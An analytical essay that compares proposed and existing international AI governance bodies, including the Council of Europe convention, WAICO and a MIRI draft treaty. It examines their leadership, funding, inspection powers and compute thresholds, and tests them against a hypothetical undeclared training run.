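Governments have signed two treaties on AI, one drawn up in Strasbourg and the other in Shanghai. Neither treaty's announced tasks include inspection, and no government has yet set up an inspectorate that could count the chips in another country's data centres. UN advisers and several groups of researchers have proposed stronger bodies. The designs differ most in who appoints and removes the head, who pays, who may order an inspection, what happens when a major power leaves, and how members update technical rules.

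### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024. States outside Europe can join. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed that September, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China took no part in the negotiations.

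The convention's parties promise that public authorities will use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can apply the convention's principles directly or deal with the risks by other means. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Ratification takes time even for supporters. The EU was among the first to sign, but the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which started the EU's formal approval, reached EU governments only in June 2025.

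The convention's conference of the parties discusses how the treaty is working and can recommend how to interpret it. Each party must report on its own measures within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Council of Europe's staff, who look after more than 200 treaties, support the conference as a hosted secretariat. They can collect reports and point out gaps, but each party supervises its own AI developers, and the staff have no right to visit a company or a data centre.

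The convention also leaves out much of what an agreement on frontier models would have to cover. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. A company could therefore train a dangerous model in secret without its government breaking the convention, at least until someone used the model.

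### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). CCTV News reported that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. By November, 38 countries had signed.

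*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. WAICO is also supposed to widen access to AI, and none of this work requires inspectors. A country that wants cheaper models and training for its engineers has a good reason to join and gives up very little.

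China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify it and wanted to get the organisation running, Yicai reported. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform. The Russian news site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused Russia's acceptance with the start of the organisation.

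*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. The ministry's summary does not cover how members will choose the organisation's head, share its costs or vote. Those rules will matter because China is already the organisation's founder, host and depositary. If China also pays most of the costs, the staff will depend on one government for nearly everything. That dependence would do little harm to a training course for Laotian engineers. It would matter more when the staff recommended a technical standard that suited Chinese companies, and it would make the organisation useless for inspecting China.

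### The UN advisers' office and their thoughts on an agency

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, made up of about 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), its final report, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. The office would report to the Secretary-General and connect the UN's existing work on AI. The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in resolution 79/325, but not the office. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does some of the work proposed for that office.

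The advisers also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend founding one yet. They wrote that governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. This caution made the report easier for governments to accept, but somebody would still have to notice when the risks had reached that level. The clearest evidence would probably come from inside AI companies, which the proposed office would have had no right to inspect.

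### A draft treaty with an International Superintelligence Agency

The most detailed design is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They argue that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. The treaty's drafters stress that they are not experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

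The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which would see the training code before the run began. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, but the agency could extend that period any number of times. It could also pause an approved run if the model showed worrying abilities.

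These limits are very low. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is about four times the limit. A government that considers superintelligence a remote danger would be unlikely to agree to this. The drafters would answer that nobody knows how much computing power is safe, and that setting the limit too high could be fatal.

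A low limit also makes the inspectors' job harder, because a smaller hidden site becomes dangerous. The draft measures chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can do up to 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days. A project of that size is smaller than those Baker and colleagues thought inspectors could check without intruding on ordinary users.

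The draft would require monitoring of almost every group of chips. Governments would have 120 days to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into sites declared to the agency. A cluster of exactly 16 could stay outside these sites, and running at half its maximum speed, it would need four years to reach the banned level. But in about two weeks it would pass 10²² operations, the level at which a run must be reported, so the treaty would still rely on some developers to report their own runs.

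Concentrating chips in fewer places has a drawback for their owners. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Daniel Stauffacher (2026) reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf during the fighting of June 2026 because the computers supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banks and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the war. Stauffacher concludes that countries need more widely distributed infrastructure, which is the opposite of what the draft treaty requires.

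### An agreement run by Washington and Beijing

In November 2025 Scher and three colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a second design, which kept the limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ operations but changed who is in charge. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries with influence over AI. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. The two powers would also keep using their own intelligence services and experts to verify each other's compliance.

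Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement cannot work without the United States and China, so it should give both governments what they want. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but no others did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to recruit nearly every state by offering security and access to computing for permitted uses, and would threaten sanctions if that failed.

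The proposers acknowledge that under their plan the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and everyone would lose useful AI capabilities. They also concede that the political will does not exist, and they set out a staged route towards the final agreement. Whether the plan is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The proposers say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it.

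### Certifying countries

Two other designs would leave most inspection to national regulators and check the regulators. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries and could refuse to buy goods made with those countries' AI.

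Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits national regulators, and individual governments decide what to do about the results. In 2021 the US aviation authority downgraded Mexico's safety rating because its regulator fell short of the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the authority restored the rating in 2023. The penalty worked because Mexican airlines needed the American market, and American AI companies do not depend on any foreign market to the same degree.

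Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes an International AI Agency in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and published online in July 2025. The agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits. It would begin with joint tests of frontier models, then develop safeguards and monitor whether governments applied them, and only later try out inspections of data centres. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not certified.

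Belfield's threshold for closer scrutiny is about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the two MIRI designs, and he expects it to rise. This scrutiny would affect only five to ten companies. He bases the plan on the supply chain. Many of its steps have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59. He admits that his scenarios would be much less attractive if computing power mattered less, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites.

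### Five questions for each design

A dash in the table means that the official summary or outline of the design does not settle the point.

| Design | Who appoints and removes the head | Who pays | Who may order an inspection | If a major power leaves | How technical rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | The host's Parliamentary Assembly elects its secretary-general | The host's members, plus a share from other parties | Nobody | Its obligations end about three months after notice | Every party must accept an amendment |
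| WAICO | – | – | No inspections announced | – | – |
| UN AI office | The UN Secretary-General | The UN | Nobody | The UN loses its dues | It makes no binding rules |
| Draft treaty with ISIA | Two-thirds of a 15-member council | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | A majority of the council | It loses the right to AI chips and may face "Protective Actions" | The director-general can act at once; the council must confirm within 30 days |
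| US–China coalition | – | – | The coalition, alongside each power's own checks | The other power has little reason to continue | The few members of the council agree |
| Trager and colleagues' certification | – | – | The organisation audits national regulators | Members restrict trade with it | The organisation revises its standards and states copy them into law |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | – | – | The agency, after trial audits | It can no longer import advanced chips | Governments and institutes develop them through the summits |

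Among the designs that include inspections or audits, only the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty has a clear answer to all five questions. Its Article III gives the director-general a four-year term that the council can renew once. Ten of the council's 15 members would have to agree to recall a director-general early. That is better protection than a simple majority, but the article lists no grounds for a recall and guarantees no hearing. It would permit much of what the labour tribunal condemned in the case of José Bustani at the OPCW.

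Renewal is the weaker point, because an appointment also takes ten votes and any six members could therefore refuse a second term. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have reserved seats, so together they would need only one more vote to do this. A director-general who had criticised two or three of these countries in the first term would have to consider the risk of being refused a second.

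In the hosted bodies, the head answers to people with wider concerns than AI. National parliamentarians elect the Council of Europe's secretary-general, and the United States and Japan, which are not members, have no vote. This may protect the AI staff, because few governments would fight over the leadership of a large organisation to punish one small unit. But the parties to the AI convention also cannot replace a head who neglects it.

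A dispute unrelated to AI can disrupt the host organisation's funding. Russia stopped paying its contribution of about €33 million a year to the Council of Europe in 2017 because its parliamentarians had lost their voting rights after the annexation of Crimea. In 2019 the Parliamentary Assembly restored those rights, and Russia resumed payment. Supporters said the compromise kept Russians' access to the European Court of Human Rights, but other members could also conclude that withholding money works.

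The draft treaty sensibly separates two kinds of income. Assessed contributions from all parties would fund the regular budget, while voluntary contributions would fund safety research and help for member states. A donor could therefore end a research programme but could not as easily choose which data centres the inspectors visited. The council would set the ceiling on each country's share. The United States and China would have permanent council seats, so they could at least argue for a ceiling that suited them.

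The difference in speed is largest for changes to technical rules. Every party must accept an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention, which is tolerable because the convention contains principles and no computing limits. Under the draft treaty, the director-general could make same-day changes to the training limits, the size of the chip clusters covered and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would create a security risk. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

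Only members present and voting would count in that vote, so if ten attended and three abstained, four votes to three would be enough. It would therefore be easier to confirm a new global limit than to recall the official who had proposed it. But if the council was divided, the old limit would return by default after a month, and a company could wait until then. If the change stood unless a majority rejected it, the director-general would have more power, but developers would have less reason to wait in the hope of a deadlock.

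Stauffacher would give part of this work to scientists. In his design, a treaty would cover only extreme risks from the most powerful models, and the UN's scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals. He compares this with bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators agreed on common standards for the few banks whose failure could bring down others and left most banking rules to national governments. Scientists would be harder to accuse of wanting more power for an inspectorate. But the panel advises on a yearly cycle, and someone would still have to decide whether its advice was binding.

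### An undeclared training run

Suppose an employee reports that a company in the United States or China is training a model in a data centre that the government has not declared. Satellite images show cooling equipment where she says it is. The site has the computing power of 50,000 H100s and is running at half speed. The company would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 11 hours and Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ in 47 days.

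Under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, a whistleblower could contact the agency directly. Article X would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented this and oblige parties to offer the whistleblower and their family asylum. The agency's analysts would compare their account with satellite images and chip records. The case would go to the council either at another party's request or based on the analysis, so the staff would not have to wait for a government to make the accusation.

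The council could then order a challenge inspection if a majority of its members, eight of 15, voted for it. No member would have a veto. But the articles do not stop the accused country from voting, and an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. If six members voted for the inspection, three voted against and six abstained, the inspection would not take place. Under a rule like the OPCW's, which requires three-quarters of the council to stop an inspection, it would go ahead.

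After an approval, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time officials could watch the building and search vehicles as they left, which would make it difficult to remove thousands of chips. This timetable is much faster than the OPCW's. The company would have passed the limit on the first morning, so the inspection would still come after the violation, but well before the model was finished.

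The weak point is the choice of inspectors, because both the inspected country and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the team. The agency is supposed to agree on lists of inspectors beforehand, and if the lists are long, this rule may cause no delay. But a government that wanted a delay could reject names until the 24 hours had passed. The article also does not specify who approves the team in place of the requesting country when the agency's own analysis started the case.

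If the United States or China refused entry, the agency could record the refusal and report what it knew. The inspectors would not need to prove what the model was for, since the draft assumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. But the training could continue. Other parties could cut off chip deliveries, but the company would already have enough chips for a 47-day run. For stronger measures, the draft refers to "Protective Actions", and a note compares a country outside the treaty creating a single superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Using force against a nuclear-armed country could cause the kind of disaster the treaty is meant to avoid.

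The US–China coalition would probably learn of the same site sooner if the other member's intelligence services were competent. If the company were Chinese, American officials could examine the evidence without asking anyone's permission and take it to the council or directly to Beijing. They might prefer to talk in private, which would let China close the site without public humiliation. This is a real advantage over a council of 15, where a leak is more likely.

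China could block almost any formal step, because a council of two needs both members' consent. Other governments would have no vote unless the council had expanded, and might hear nothing until the two had settled the matter or fallen out. If China stopped cooperating, the United States would keep its satellites and spies, and could threaten to start training again. That threat might well work, since each side joined to stop the other, but carrying it out would end the agreement and restart the race.

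The coalition would be much stronger if the site were in a third country. The United States and China could then combine their intelligence and apply joint pressure, which few governments could resist. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project as possible measures. The design therefore controls other countries far better than its two founders.

In Belfield's design, the employee would first go to her own country's regulator, which could halt the run and take away the company's chips. This is the most practical arrangement if the company has deceived its government, because an inspector with a domestic warrant can enter a building the same afternoon without waiting for an international vote. It is the least useful if the government ordered the run. The international agency could then demand an explanation and eventually withdraw its certificate,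 but data-centre inspections are the last stage of the plan and might not exist yet.

The chip agreement would then cut the country off from imports of advanced chips. This would be a heavy penalty for a country that buys all its chips abroad, but for China it would add little to the American export controls already in force, and would give Chinese manufacturers another reason to make their own. American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, so a cut-off would hurt the United States only if Taiwan stopped manufacturing them or the Netherlands stopped selling the machines that print them. In either case, the existing 50,000 chips would keep running.

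None of the proposed bodies could force entry to an American or Chinese data centre. The draft treaty would do most to make a refusal public, because its staff could start a case and all parties would have a share in the council. The coalition would be best at settling a case quietly, and Belfield's agency would be best at catching violations by a company whose government wanted to know about them.

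### Whether rival bodies would split the field

Organisations working on the same problem may hinder one another. *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, points out that no G7 country and no EU member was among WAICO's 29 original signatories. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's convention and China has not. Antonio Guterres has warned of "fragmented AI spheres". If the American and Chinese camps each built an inspectorate, each would inspect its own side, and neither would believe the other's reports.

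A split would also let a country that disliked one body's reporting rules join another with easier ones and still claim to support international governance. Small states would have to fill in several forms with the same few officials. The UN's advisers counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives they examined. Adding initiatives that each meet in a different city will not help these countries.

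The existing bodies overlap less than their names suggest. The Council of Europe's convention is about human rights law, while WAICO is mainly about standards and access to technology. Georgia has signed both. Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony, and the next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He apparently did not see WAICO as a threat to the UN's work, although he was unlikely to criticise it while addressing his hosts.

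Several bodies have shared nuclear inspection for decades. The European Atomic Energy Community, founded in 1957, has its own inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's at European plants. Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, and the IAEA checks both countries. These arrangements work because the bodies use compatible records and the IAEA can reach its own conclusions. An American-led body and a Chinese-led one could share AI inspection in the same way if they agreed early on how to count chips and report training runs.

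Supporters of a small start also reply that successful treaties often begin with few members. The 1947 trade agreement that led to the World Trade Organization had 23 members, and the WTO now has 166. France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who doubted that most treaties change much, argued in 1998 that it can be better to begin with the governments that want strict rules and admit others later. If everyone joins at the start, the least willing members keep the rules weak, and weak rules are hard to tighten afterwards.

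WAICO added nine members within four months, but it is a poor test of this argument, because signing has required almost nothing of governments so far and many of them probably expect to receive help. They would have less reason to join a body that limited what they could train. Stauffacher thinks most countries will refuse to join such a body unless it also gives them access to computing power and open models, and that they will want the money early, because many feel that the nuclear powers never kept a similar promise.

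Parties to the ozone treaty agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a refrigerator manufacturer in one of those countries risked losing its supplies and customers. Many governments joined within a few years, and a fund that helped poorer members pay for substitutes made it easier for them to join. The chip agreement and the draft treaty both copy the trade ban, which requires a founding group that controls something outsiders need.

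The 20 states behind the September 2026 call for an international institution did not at first include the United States or China, and a group without either could not limit most frontier training. It could still be useful if it included the right suppliers. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, South Korea makes much of the fast memory, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals. Together they could require buyers of these products to accept inspections. So far the Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted exports mainly to China, partly under American pressure. Requiring American companies to accept inspections would be a much bigger step, and the supplier countries would need to be confident that the United States would not punish them.
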